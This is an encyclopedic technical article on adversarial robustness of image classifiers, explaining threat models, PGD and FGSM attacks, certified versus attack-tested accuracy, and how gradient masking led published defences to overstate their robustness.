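# Adversarial robustness: attack benchmarks, certified guarantees and the gap between them

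## Adversarial examples and two ways to claim robustness

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning model keeps giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of categories. A classifier that labels ordinary photographs almost perfectly can mislabel the same photographs after changes too small for a person to notice. To measure robustness, an evaluator can either attack the classifier and count the images on which the attack fails, or try to prove, image by image, that no change within a stated limit would succeed. The two methods usually give different numbers for the same classifier, and the true figure lies between them.

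### Classifiers, scores and gradients

The usual test bed is CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs that Alex Krizhevsky created with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton. Each belongs to exactly one of ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship or truck. Training uses 50,000 of the images and testing uses the other 10,000, with 1,000 from each class. An image measures 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, so a classifier receives it as a list of 3,072 numbers.

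A neural network trained on CIFAR-10 turns the 3,072 numbers in an image into ten scores, called logits, one per class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. Suppose a picture of a horse gets 4.1 for horse, 3.6 for deer and less for everything else. The prediction is right, and the margin (the score for the correct class minus the highest score for any other class) is 0.5. To cause an error, an attacker has to push the margin below zero.

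The gradient of the margin shows an attacker how to change the image. It is a list of 3,072 slopes, one for each input number, and each slope is the rate at which the margin changes as that number rises slightly. Attackers often use the gradient of the loss instead. The loss is a single number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Training also uses gradients, but to change the network's weights rather than the image.

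An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong, with a change small enough that the right answer stays the same. The idea is older than deep learning. Biggio and Roli (2017) recount in *Wild Patterns* that researchers showed in 2004 that a few well-chosen edits could get a spam email past a linear filter and leave it readable. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change that would make a deep network give a wrong label of their choosing. They found a barely visible one for every image they tried, on every network they studied, and coined the term "adversarial example". In one demonstration, AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled a row of altered photographs of unrelated subjects "ostrich". NIST (2025), the US standards agency, credits a second group with independently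 finding an effective gradient method in the same year; that work is now available as Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*.

These changes lower accuracy far more than random noise does. Szegedy and colleagues added noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and the network still got about half right. Adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero.

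In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used simple arithmetic to explain why these attacks work. If a score is a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m, an attacker who moves each input by ε in the direction set by the sign of its weight shifts the score by ε × m × n, because the small effects all add up. With 3,072 inputs, weights of average size 0.01 and an ε of about 0.03, each input contributes around 0.0003 and the total is close to 1, enough to change the classification of the horse above. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. They also tested a simple linear model that told 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. Shifting each pixel by a quarter of the brightness scale raised the error to 99%, though the change, while visible, did not stop a person from reading the digits. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow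 and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same attack to work.

### The threat model

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which specifies what the attacker may do. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and point out that without one, a claim is either impossible to falsify or trivially false.

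An attacker usually wants any wrong label, but sometimes wants a particular one. The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access, which includes the model's structure, weights and any built-in defence, to black-box access, where the attacker can at most submit inputs and read the answers. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming white-box access, following the principle in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when its design is public. A model that is robust to white-box attackers is also robust to black-box attackers, but the reverse is not necessarily true.

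Capability is the set of changes the attacker may make, and here the convention is a perturbation budget, ε, measured in some norm. A norm is a way of giving a list of changes a single size. Two dominate:

- The maximum norm (written ℓ∞) is the largest change to any one of the 3,072 numbers. All of them may move at once, each by up to ε.
- The Euclidean norm (ℓ2) is ordinary length: square every change, add the squares and take the root. A large change in one place uses up budget that the attacker could have spread over the rest.

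The best-known budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in the maximum norm. Papers rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, so 8/255 means eight of the original brightness levels, and a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. Each value changes by at most about 3% of its range, but there are too many allowed images to test them all. Counting whole levels only, a mid-toned image has 17 options for each of its 3,072 values, so the number of allowed images has about 3,780 digits.

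A budget in one norm has no exact equivalent in another. An attacker who changes every value by the full 8/255 makes a change of Euclidean length 1.74, whereas a common Euclidean budget is 108/255, or 0.42. That Euclidean budget allows a change of about two levels in every value, or of 108 levels in a single value, where the maximum-norm budget allows only 8.

Researchers disagree about whether changes of 8/255 are imperceptible. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, say they are on CIFAR-10. At 16/255 they find that some images look partly altered, and at 32/255 the changes are plain and often lead a person to label the picture differently. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, showed people images that had fooled their most robust network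 at 8/255. They estimated that the original label no longer fitted about 10% of attacked images, including one of a horse that no longer looked like a horse. The study was small, but if its estimate is right, a person would score around 90% on the benchmark, which accepts only the original label, and a perfect score would be the wrong target. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) raises a different objection, that a standard attack at 8/255 leaves traces so strong that simple detection programs catch nearly every altered image.

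Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers do not have to keep their changes within a norm bound. They defend the convention by arguing that it is exact enough to test, and that a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

### Four measures of accuracy

Fix a classifier, a set of labelled test images and a threat model. Four percentages describe the result.

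- Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly.
- True robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every allowed change.
- Empirical robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly after a given attack.
- Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier, a program that looks for proofs, has established that the label is correct under every allowed change.

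People want to know true robust accuracy but can rarely compute it. To see why the last two bracket it, take a single image and let m\* be the smallest margin the classifier produces anywhere in the allowed set. The image counts towards true robust accuracy exactly when m\* is above zero. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, state the problem in this form and note that finding m\* exactly is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

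An attack tries some of the allowed images and reports the lowest margin it finds. That figure can equal m\* or lie above it, never below, since m\* is the minimum over all of them. A verifier works from the other side and calculates a number that m\* cannot fall below. Hence, for every image:

lower bound from the verifier ≤ m\* ≤ lowest margin found by the attack

If the left-hand number is positive, so is m\*, and the image is robust. If m\* is positive, so is the right-hand number, and the attack fails. Every certified image is therefore truly robust, and every truly robust image survives every attack. Counting images gives the ordering:

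certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy

Clean accuracy sits above all three, because leaving the image alone is also an allowed change.

*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports both bounds for a CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 81.1%. At a Euclidean budget of 36/255, its certified accuracy is 69.9% and its empirical accuracy, measured with a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack, is 76.1%. At 108/255, they are 40.4% and 62.6%, so the network's true robust accuracy at that budget could be anywhere within a range of 22 percentage points.

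The ordering holds only if both figures refer to the same model, images and threat model. A larger network in the same paper has a certified accuracy of 70.6% but an empirical robust accuracy of 21.0%, because the proofs cover Euclidean changes of 36/255, while the attack made maximum-norm changes of 8/255. The verifier must also be sound, which *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) defines as never certifying an input that is not robust. Finally, the model must be deterministic, giving the same answer to the same image each time. Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, does not meet this condition. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) explains that the method's certified accuracy is an estimate from random samples, so the lower bound holds with high probability but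 not with certainty.

Measuring certified accuracy also requires the correct labels. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that a certificate guarantees only that the prediction stays the same, not that it is correct. A program that answered "frog" to everything would be certified on every CIFAR-10 image, but its certified accuracy would be 10%.

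### What an attack or a proof settles

A successful attack produces an altered image that anyone can feed to the classifier to confirm that it is not robust on that input. A failed attack does not show that the classifier is robust, because attacks search by rules of thumb and, as Kaulen and colleagues observe, can miss adversarial examples that exist. Even a large number of random tests can miss a rare failure. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails once in a billion tries, and a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding the fault.

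When a verifier succeeds, it proves that the region it checked contains no adversarial examples, so no future attack can find one there. When it fails, an adversarial example may exist, or the verifier's bound may be too loose to prove that none does. Mangal and colleagues call a verifier incomplete if it can stop without an answer, and they warn against treating its failure as evidence that an adversarial example exists. Complete verifiers always settle the question if given enough time, but they struggle with networks of modern size.

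The two kinds of claim also differ in what refutes them. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, note that a single counterexample inside the certified region refutes a certificate, whereas no single example can refute an empirical percentage, because the percentage already allows for failures. A score of 62.6% under AutoAttack means that 37.4% of the images failed. If a new attack breaks one more, the score is still an accurate record of AutoAttack's result, and only the best available upper bound on robust accuracy falls. *RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard, lists that bound in a separate column. One early entry scored 66.58% under AutoAttack and 66.56% under the strongest known evaluation, a difference of two images in 10,000.

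Suppose a classifier correctly labels 85 of 100 unmodified test images. Under attack, it still labels 70 correctly, and a verifier certifies 40 as robust.

| Images | Attack | Verifier | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | failed | found a proof | robust |
| 30 | failed | found no proof | undecided |
| 30 | succeeded, or had no need to | found no proof | not robust |

The bottom row holds the 15 images that the classifier got wrong from the start and the 15 that the attack broke. (Some papers report the attack's success rate instead, and count only images that were right to begin with. Here that rate is 15 out of 85, or 18%, for the same result that appears above as 70% robust accuracy.)

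For the 30 images in the middle, the evaluator knows that the classifier labels them correctly when unaltered, that this attack did not find a damaging change and that this verifier did not rule one out. The true figure could be anywhere from 40%, if none of the 30 are robust, to 70%, if all of them are. The data don't favour the midpoint of 55%, and the other 70 images are a poor guide because these 30 are the ones that neither method settled.

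Stronger attacks and better verifiers can both shrink this group. If a stronger attack breaks 12 of the 30 images, the upper bound drops to 58%. If a better verifier then certifies 5 of the remaining 18, the lower bound rises to 45%, leaving 13 images unresolved. If an attack broke one of the 40 certified images, there would be an error in the verifier or in how it was applied, and the other 39 certificates would need checking too because they came from the same program.

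## What a projected gradient descent attack measures

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is an attack that alters an image in many small steps, each chosen to raise the classifier's loss. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) called PGD the most popular way to test robustness and observed that most papers relied only on it or on weaker versions of it. Because PGD is a search, the accuracy measured with it depends on the search settings as well as on the classifier.

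### From one step to many

PGD grew out of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues derived from their argument that networks behave almost linearly. FGSM computes the gradient of the loss once, at the unaltered image, and moves every pixel value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and L the loss. ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and "sign" replaces each slope in it with +1, −1 or 0. The steepness of a slope doesn't matter, because the maximum norm lets every pixel value change by the full allowed amount at once.

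For logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, FGSM finds the most damaging change within the budget. In a deep network, the slopes at x describe the loss only near x, and they can flatten or reverse before the image has moved by ε. FGSM still works well against undefended networks. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to make a deep network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits with a budget of a quarter of the brightness scale.

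*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes an attack by Alexey Kurakin and others that takes several smaller steps, recomputing the gradient along the way, and clips the result to the same budget. It produces better results than the single step. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues started the search from a random point and made PGD the standard attack. Carlini and colleagues consider the two methods nearly identical apart from the random start.

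### The attack step by step

1. Choose a random starting image within the budget, for example by adding a random amount between −ε and ε to each pixel value.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step size, α, in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project the result back into the allowed set. In the maximum norm, this means returning any value that has moved more than ε from its original to the nearest allowed value. Values must also stay within the normal pixel range.
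5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.
6. Restart from a new random image and do it all again, as often as the evaluator can afford.

Steps 2 to 4 fit into one formula:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) )

The image after t steps is x⁽ᵗ⁾, and Π is the projection. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 brightness levels, a step size of 2 and, for their hardest test, 20 steps. Take a red value of 120, which may range from 112 to 128. If it starts at 125 and its slope stays positive, it goes to 127, then to 129, and the projection brings it back to 128. (The attack climbs the loss, despite the word "descent", which comes from the usual task of making a loss smaller.)

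The loss is usually cross-entropy or the margin loss. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. The margin loss is the margin with its sign reversed, so raising it lowers the margin.

### A network small enough to attack by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two classes. The correct class always scores c. The wrong class scores ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. The margin is therefore

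m(x) = c − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The clean input is (0, 0), and the attacker may move each coordinate by up to 1, so the allowed set is a square with corners at (±1, ±1). The margin is c at the clean input and c − 2 at its worst, which occurs everywhere on the right-hand edge of the square, where x₁ = 1. If c is 1.5, the worst margin is −0.5, so the input is breakable.

Suppose PGD uses the margin loss and a step size of 0.5, starting at (0.2, 0.1). Both ReLUs have positive inputs there, so the margin is c − 2x₁ and its gradient is (−2, 0). To lower the margin, the attack increases x₁ and leaves x₂ unchanged. The first step reaches (0.7, 0.1), where the margin is 0.1. The second would reach (1.2, 0.1), but the projection returns it to (1, 0.1), which is the worst case, with a margin of −0.5.

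If the attack starts at (−0.5, 0), both ReLUs receive −0.5 and output 0, and small movements do not change that. The gradient is (0, 0), so the attack stays where it is, however many steps it runs. It reports a margin of 1.5 and counts a breakable input as robust. The same happens from the clean input (0, 0) if the software sets the slope of ReLU at 0 to 0. With a slope of 1, the gradient there would be (−2, 0) and the attack would succeed.

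This is a small example of gradient masking, in which the model is not robust but its gradients are useless to an attacker. The attack's output does not reveal the masking, because PGD from (0, 0) would fail in exactly the same way with c = 2.5, where the input really is robust.

Random starts help here. Both ReLUs are off in the triangle between the centre and the two left corners, which is a quarter of the square. From almost anywhere else, PGD reaches the right-hand edge in at most four steps of 0.5. A single random start therefore misses the adversarial example one time in four, and ten independent starts all miss it about once in a million. If every image in a test set behaved like this input with c = 1.5, true robust accuracy would be 0%. Measured robust accuracy would be 100% with PGD from the clean image, about 25% with one random start, and almost exactly 0% with ten.

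### What the score depends on

A PGD score is the empirical robust accuracy under a search with a particular loss, step size, number of steps and number of restarts. The label "PGD-20" gives only the number of steps.

Two papers can use that label for different attacks. Mądry and colleagues took 20 steps of 0.25ε each, enough to move a pixel value by 5ε in total. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) mostly used steps of 0.15ε, so its 20 steps cover 3ε. *The Shape of Events* (2026) sets the step size to 2.5ε divided by the number of steps, so the total is always 2.5ε. A value that starts at one end of its range has to move 2ε to reach the other, and a search with many tiny steps may never get there. In the toy network with c = 1.5, ten steps of 0.05 from (0.2, 0.1) end at (0.7, 0.1) with a margin of 0.1, so the attack fails, whereas two steps of 0.5 succeeded.

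*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) found this problem in classifiers of tabular cybersecurity data. PGD with ten steps of 0.01 was a weaker attack than FGSM, which takes a single step. Ten steps of 0.01 can move a value by at most 0.1, while the study's budgets went up to 0.30. PGD grew stronger with larger steps, but overtook FGSM only at step sizes of 0.05 and above.

Steps can also be too large. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, compared step sizes for a ten-step attack built on some detectors and tested on another. At a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, the attack succeeded 64.8% of the time with steps of 0.01 and 40.1% with steps of 0.05. At 16/255, steps of 0.03 worked best. A step size that suits one budget may therefore weaken the attack at another, even with the same number of steps.

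More steps do not always make a stronger attack either. PGD with a fixed step size chooses each move from the current image alone, so if it returns to an image it has already visited, it repeats the same moves forever. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) showed that this often happens on images the attack cannot break. Typically, the search bounces between two points on the boundary of the allowed set. Stopping at the first repeat gave exactly the same robust accuracy as the full run, with up to 96% less computation. When PGD succeeds, it is usually quick. Against an undefended classifier for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the median was three steps. Some images took thousands, so a short run can miss adversarial examples that a longer one would find.

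Random restarts sometimes lower a network's measured accuracy when extra steps have little effect. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports a CIFAR-10 network whose accuracy fell only from 57.4% to 57.2% when the attack took 100 steps from one start. An outside evaluator combined 100 steps with 1,000 random restarts and measured 52.9%. That test used only 1,000 images, so sampling error may account for part of the drop.

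The starting point can matter even when the gradient is never zero. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, give an example with one input and three classes, all with linear scores. Moving left eventually lets one wrong class overtake the correct one, while moving right brings the other wrong class closer but never lets it overtake within the budget. PGD on the margin loss moves toward whichever wrong class is ahead at its starting point, so half of all random starts end on the right, where the attack fails. At least one of two random starts succeeds 75% of the time. Gowal and colleagues instead target each wrong class in turn, which always succeeds in this example. On a CIFAR-10 network, one restart per target class beat hundreds of restarts of ordinary PGD.

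Changing the loss alone can change the measured accuracy by several percentage points. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) attacked one network for CIFAR-100, a version of the dataset with 100 classes, with three losses separately. The network's accuracy was 32.9% under the weakest loss and 28.1% under the strongest. Switching between losses during a single run lowered it to 27.6%.

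The rule for counting successful attacks also varies. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) counts an image as broken if the model misclassifies it at any step of any restart. Doldo and colleagues found that the standard PGD code in three popular software packages does not check for success at intermediate steps, so an evaluator who looks only at the final image can miss an adversarial example produced earlier in the run.

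Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting every setting and using at least ten random starts. They also suggest doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack succeeds on more images. If it does, the first run was too short. Otherwise, the search has probably settled, though possibly in the wrong place. In the toy network, for example, a search stuck at (−0.5, 0) always passes this test. Croce and Hein found that the loss levels off after a few steps unless the steps are extremely small, and concluded that the number of steps is a misleading measure of an attack's strength. Their attack, AutoAttack, adjusts the step size automatically.

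### Training against PGD

PGD also became the basis of the best-known defence. In adversarial training, the network learns from images that an attack has already altered. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM in 2014 and cut their digit network's error on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues restated the aim as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ: E[ maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

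S is the set of allowed changes, δ is one such change, and E is the average over images x and labels y from the data. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the change that raises the loss most, and in the outer minimum, the trainer looks for weights that keep the loss low under that change.

For each batch of training images, PGD takes seven steps from a random start, and the trainer then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. PGD attacks each image again the next time it comes up, because the weights have changed. Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation, justifies treating the altered image as fixed during the weight update. If δ is the worst change for the current weights, the slope of the loss at x + δ with respect to the weights shows how to reduce the worst-case loss. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum. ReLUs make the loss non-smooth,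 and PGD finds only a good approximation of the maximum, so the theorem motivates the method but does not certify anything. In the experiments, the loss on attacked training images still fell steadily.

The attack used in training strongly affects a network's robustness. Mądry and colleagues trained the same large CIFAR-10 network in three ways and tested each version at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

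| Training images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Altered by FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Altered by PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The network trained on FGSM images was more accurate on FGSM-attacked images than on clean ones, because it had learned to recognise the narrow set of changes that FGSM makes. PGD made it misclassify every image. Training against PGD instead lowered clean accuracy by about eight points but gave the network real resistance to a multi-step attack.

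### How the Madry network held up

The same group trained another network by this method for a public competition and released its weights in December 2017. *cifar10 challenge* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) listed the first three results in the table below. Gowal and colleagues added the next two in 2019, and Croce and Hein added the last in 2020. All six use a budget of 8/255.

| Attack | Empirical robust accuracy |
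|---|---|
| FGSM | 55.55% |
| PGD, 20 steps, one start | 47.04% |
| PGD, 20 steps, 10 restarts | 45.21% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps, 180 restarts, tuned settings | 44.51% |
| PGD aimed at each wrong class in turn, plus the margin loss | 44.03% |
| AutoAttack | 44.04% |

The drop from 47.04% to 44.04% amounts to 300 images out of 10,000, even though the tuned PGD attack alone computed up to 180,000 gradients per image, compared with 20 for the original. By contrast, eight of the 49 deterministic models that Croce and Hein tested scored more than 30 percentage points below their published figures.

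Part of the explanation is that adversarial training does not rely on disrupting the attacker's gradients. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven did rely on this, for example by adding randomness or steps with no usable gradient. New attacks worked around the disruption and defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. The Madry defence instead changes the network's weights so that fewer adversarial examples exist within the budget. It also claimed only modest robustness, and Athalye and colleagues did not overturn its claim of 47% accuracy under attack.

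The shape of the loss also made the first evaluation good. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The searches ended at many different points but with very similar losses, so a single start usually did nearly as well as the best. Gowal and colleagues later found that adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks are almost linear near the test images. Gradients are most informative when a network is close to linear, so later attacks could find little that the first evaluation had missed.

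*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) argues that Madry-style training does produce misleading gradients. Its evidence includes a plot of the gradients of a network trained on a synthetic two-dimensional dataset. Results on the CIFAR-10 network suggest otherwise. Croce and Hein also attacked it with a method that uses no gradients, which should have had the advantage if the gradients were misleading. That attack left accuracy at 53.10%, whereas their version of PGD with the cross-entropy loss lowered it to 44.75%.

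These are all upper bounds, and the network's true robust accuracy may be lower than 44.03%. Later networks have exceeded that figure, but the training method is still in use. In April 2026, the network ranked tenth on RobustBench was adversarially trained with 20 million extra synthetic images and had a robust accuracy of 67.31%.

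## Why attack-tested robustness is often overstated

Stronger attacks lowered the Madry network's measured robustness by three percentage points over three years, while many other published defences lost nearly all of theirs. The original figures for those other defences were too high because the first attacks had failed for technical reasons.

Most of these failures involve gradient masking, as in the two-input network above, where PGD starting at (−0.5, 0) has no slope to follow. Athalye and colleagues call masking "obfuscated gradients" when it results from a defence's design rather than from what a network happens to learn. Such gradients may be shattered (missing or wrong), stochastic (varying at random), or vanishing or exploding (too small or too large to use). Even with good gradients, an evaluator can overstate robustness by choosing the wrong loss or by testing a randomised defence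 too few times.

### Large scores and vanishing gradients

Multiplying every score by 100 changes no prediction and leaves true robust accuracy exactly where it was. It can still defeat PGD with the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient is

∇ₓL = −(1 − p_y) ∇ₓz_y + Σ p_i ∇ₓz_i

Here z_y and p_y are the network's score and probability for the correct class, z_i and p_i are its score and probability for a wrong class i, and the sum is over all wrong classes. Larger scores push p_y towards 1 and every p_i towards 0, so both terms shrink.

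When PGD starts at (0.2, 0.1) on the two-input network with c = 1.5, the margin is 1.1. With only two classes, the cross-entropy gradient is the negative of the margin's gradient, multiplied by the probability of the wrong class.

| Scores multiplied by | Margin | Probability of the wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 11 | 0.000017 |
| 100 | 110 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸, which the computer stores as 0 |

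Networks typically calculate in single precision, which cannot represent positive values smaller than about 10⁻⁴⁵. PGD needs only the sign of each slope, but in the last row the slopes round to zero, so their sign is also zero and the attack never moves. With the margin loss, PGD from the same start reaches an adversarial example in two steps of 0.5 at all three scales.

Croce and Hein found the same problem in a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and others published in 2019. Its clean accuracy was 81.30%. A PGD-type attack on the cross-entropy loss reduced this only to 79.67%, while the full AutoAttack set reduced it to 40.22%. In a separate test on 1,000 images, nearly every entry of the gradient was exactly zero, and simply dividing the network's scores by a constant gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness. The network's developers had reported 43.17%, close to the AutoAttack result,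 but an evaluator who relied on cross-entropy alone would have reported nearly twice the correct figure.

The margin loss is safer, though extreme scaling of the scores could in principle make it fail too. AutoAttack therefore includes a loss that divides the margin by another difference between scores, so scaling all the scores by the same factor doesn't change the loss.

Gradients can also vanish or explode when a defence runs a network repeatedly on its own output, for instance to clean up an image before classifying it. The gradient through such a loop is a product with one factor per pass. Over 100 passes, halving the gradient each time shrinks it by a factor of about 10³⁰, while increasing it by half each time enlarges it by a factor of about 4 × 10¹⁷. Athalye and colleagues avoided differentiating through the loop by searching for adversarial images only among those the loop leaves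 unchanged.

### Rounding and randomness

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classification. Values of 117, 118 and 119 all become 112, so the slope is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But an attacker can raise 118 to 121, which rounds to 128, so a change of 3 levels in the pixel becomes a change of 16 in the classifier's input.

Athalye and colleagues attack defences that contain non-differentiable steps, such as rounding, with a method they call backward pass differentiable approximation. The attack runs the real defence to get its scores, but computes the gradient as if a smooth function had replaced the rounding. When a step barely alters the image, the simplest approach is to leave it out of the gradient calculation. This makes each update to the image slightly wrong, so the attack may need more updates. *Shared Vulnerabilities in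 Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares several image-cleaning defences and reports that this shortcut works for blurring and JPEG compression, which stay close enough to the original image, but fails for cleaning with a diffusion model, which changes even unattacked images too much.

A network can also have gradients that exist but mislead attacks. The "k-winners-take-all" defence keeps only the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. Small changes to the image alter which outputs survive, so the network's scores change abruptly. Its developers reported 52.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. When Croce and Hein tested it, one gradient-based attack failed on every image, but an attack that used no gradients cut accuracy to 20.44%. A longer run of the second attack on 500 images left 8.0%.

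Other defences add noise or transform the image at random, so the gradient differs each time. An attacker who follows one random gradient may be following mostly noise. The standard remedy, expectation over transformation (EOT), averages the gradient over n random draws:

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x))

Here t is the random transformation, tᵢ is its i-th draw, and f is the function of the classifier's output that the attack tries to change. Averaging over 20 independent draws, as Croce and Hein did, reduces the random part of the gradient by a factor of about 4.5. An attack that uses only one or two draws can fail on a model that has no real robustness.

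Randomness in a defence also complicates the count of robust images. Suppose an altered image fools a defence on 20% of draws. An evaluator who classifies it once will record it as robust four times out of five. An attacker who can submit it ten times has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) criticises single evaluations for understating this risk. If the defence instead takes a majority vote over many draws, the same image will almost always get the right label. A robustness figure for a randomised defence therefore means little unless the evaluator states how many draws it covers and how they are combined.

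### Losses that favour the wrong image

An attack that finds the image with the highest cross-entropy loss can still miss an adversarial example, because that image may be classified correctly. Suppose a network classifies two altered versions of a horse photograph. For the first, it assigns a probability of 0.40 to horse and 0.30 each to deer and a third class. For the second, it assigns 0.45 to horse, 0.50 to deer and 0.05 to the third class. Only the second is an adversarial example, but the first has the higher loss because cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class.

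In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. Many of the evaluations they examined used inconsistent losses. The margin loss is a better choice because its maximum is positive whenever an adversarial example exists.

### The studies of 2018 and 2020

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They left out two defences with proofs and one that claimed only black-box security. All nine papers had argued that their methods withstood adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence by someone who knows how it works.

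Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients. Within each paper's own threat model, the new attacks reduced the accuracy of four of them to 0%, one to 5%, one to 9% and one to 55%. Three of the seven were tested without the adversarial training that their developers had proposed adding. The 55% is less reassuring than it looks. The principle behind that defence gives 0% in theory, but imperfections in the implementation made the theoretically best attack fail.

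Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks then rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To find out whether the new evaluations were sound, they selected thirteen peer-reviewed defences from three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, each illustrating a distinct idea. They reported on every defence they had initially selected, including some that turned out to fail in similar ways.

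They circumvented all thirteen defences and reduced the accuracy of most to that of an undefended model. The developers of twelve defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply. The attacks needed no new techniques and were consistently simpler than those in the original papers.

A common mistake was to reuse an "adaptive" attack that had broken an earlier defence without changing it to suit the new one. Some evaluators attacked only part of the system, or added terms that made the loss harder to optimise. Others combined their defence with adversarial training but got less robustness than adversarial training gives alone, because the attack used in training could not reliably find adversarial examples.

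Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences. They claimed only that the published tests had not established the value of the ideas behind the defences, not that those ideas were worthless.

### Diffusion purification

The most prominent recent case is diffusion purification, a defence that uses diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The defence adds enough random noise to an incoming image to drown out an attacker's changes, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. An ordinary classifier labels the cleaned image. The method needs no adversarial training and seemed very robust.

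Diffusion-based purification is also hard to attack properly. The gradient has to pass through dozens of denoising steps, which takes a lot of memory, and the noise differs on every run. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, questioned whether attacks developed for adversarially trained networks were suitable for testing it. *ADBM* (2024) judged the existing adaptive tests insufficient and used full gradients with many random draws. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) gave the attacker access to the random numbers and concluded that the defence works mainly by using randomness to hide effective attack directions, rather than by removing the attacker's changes.

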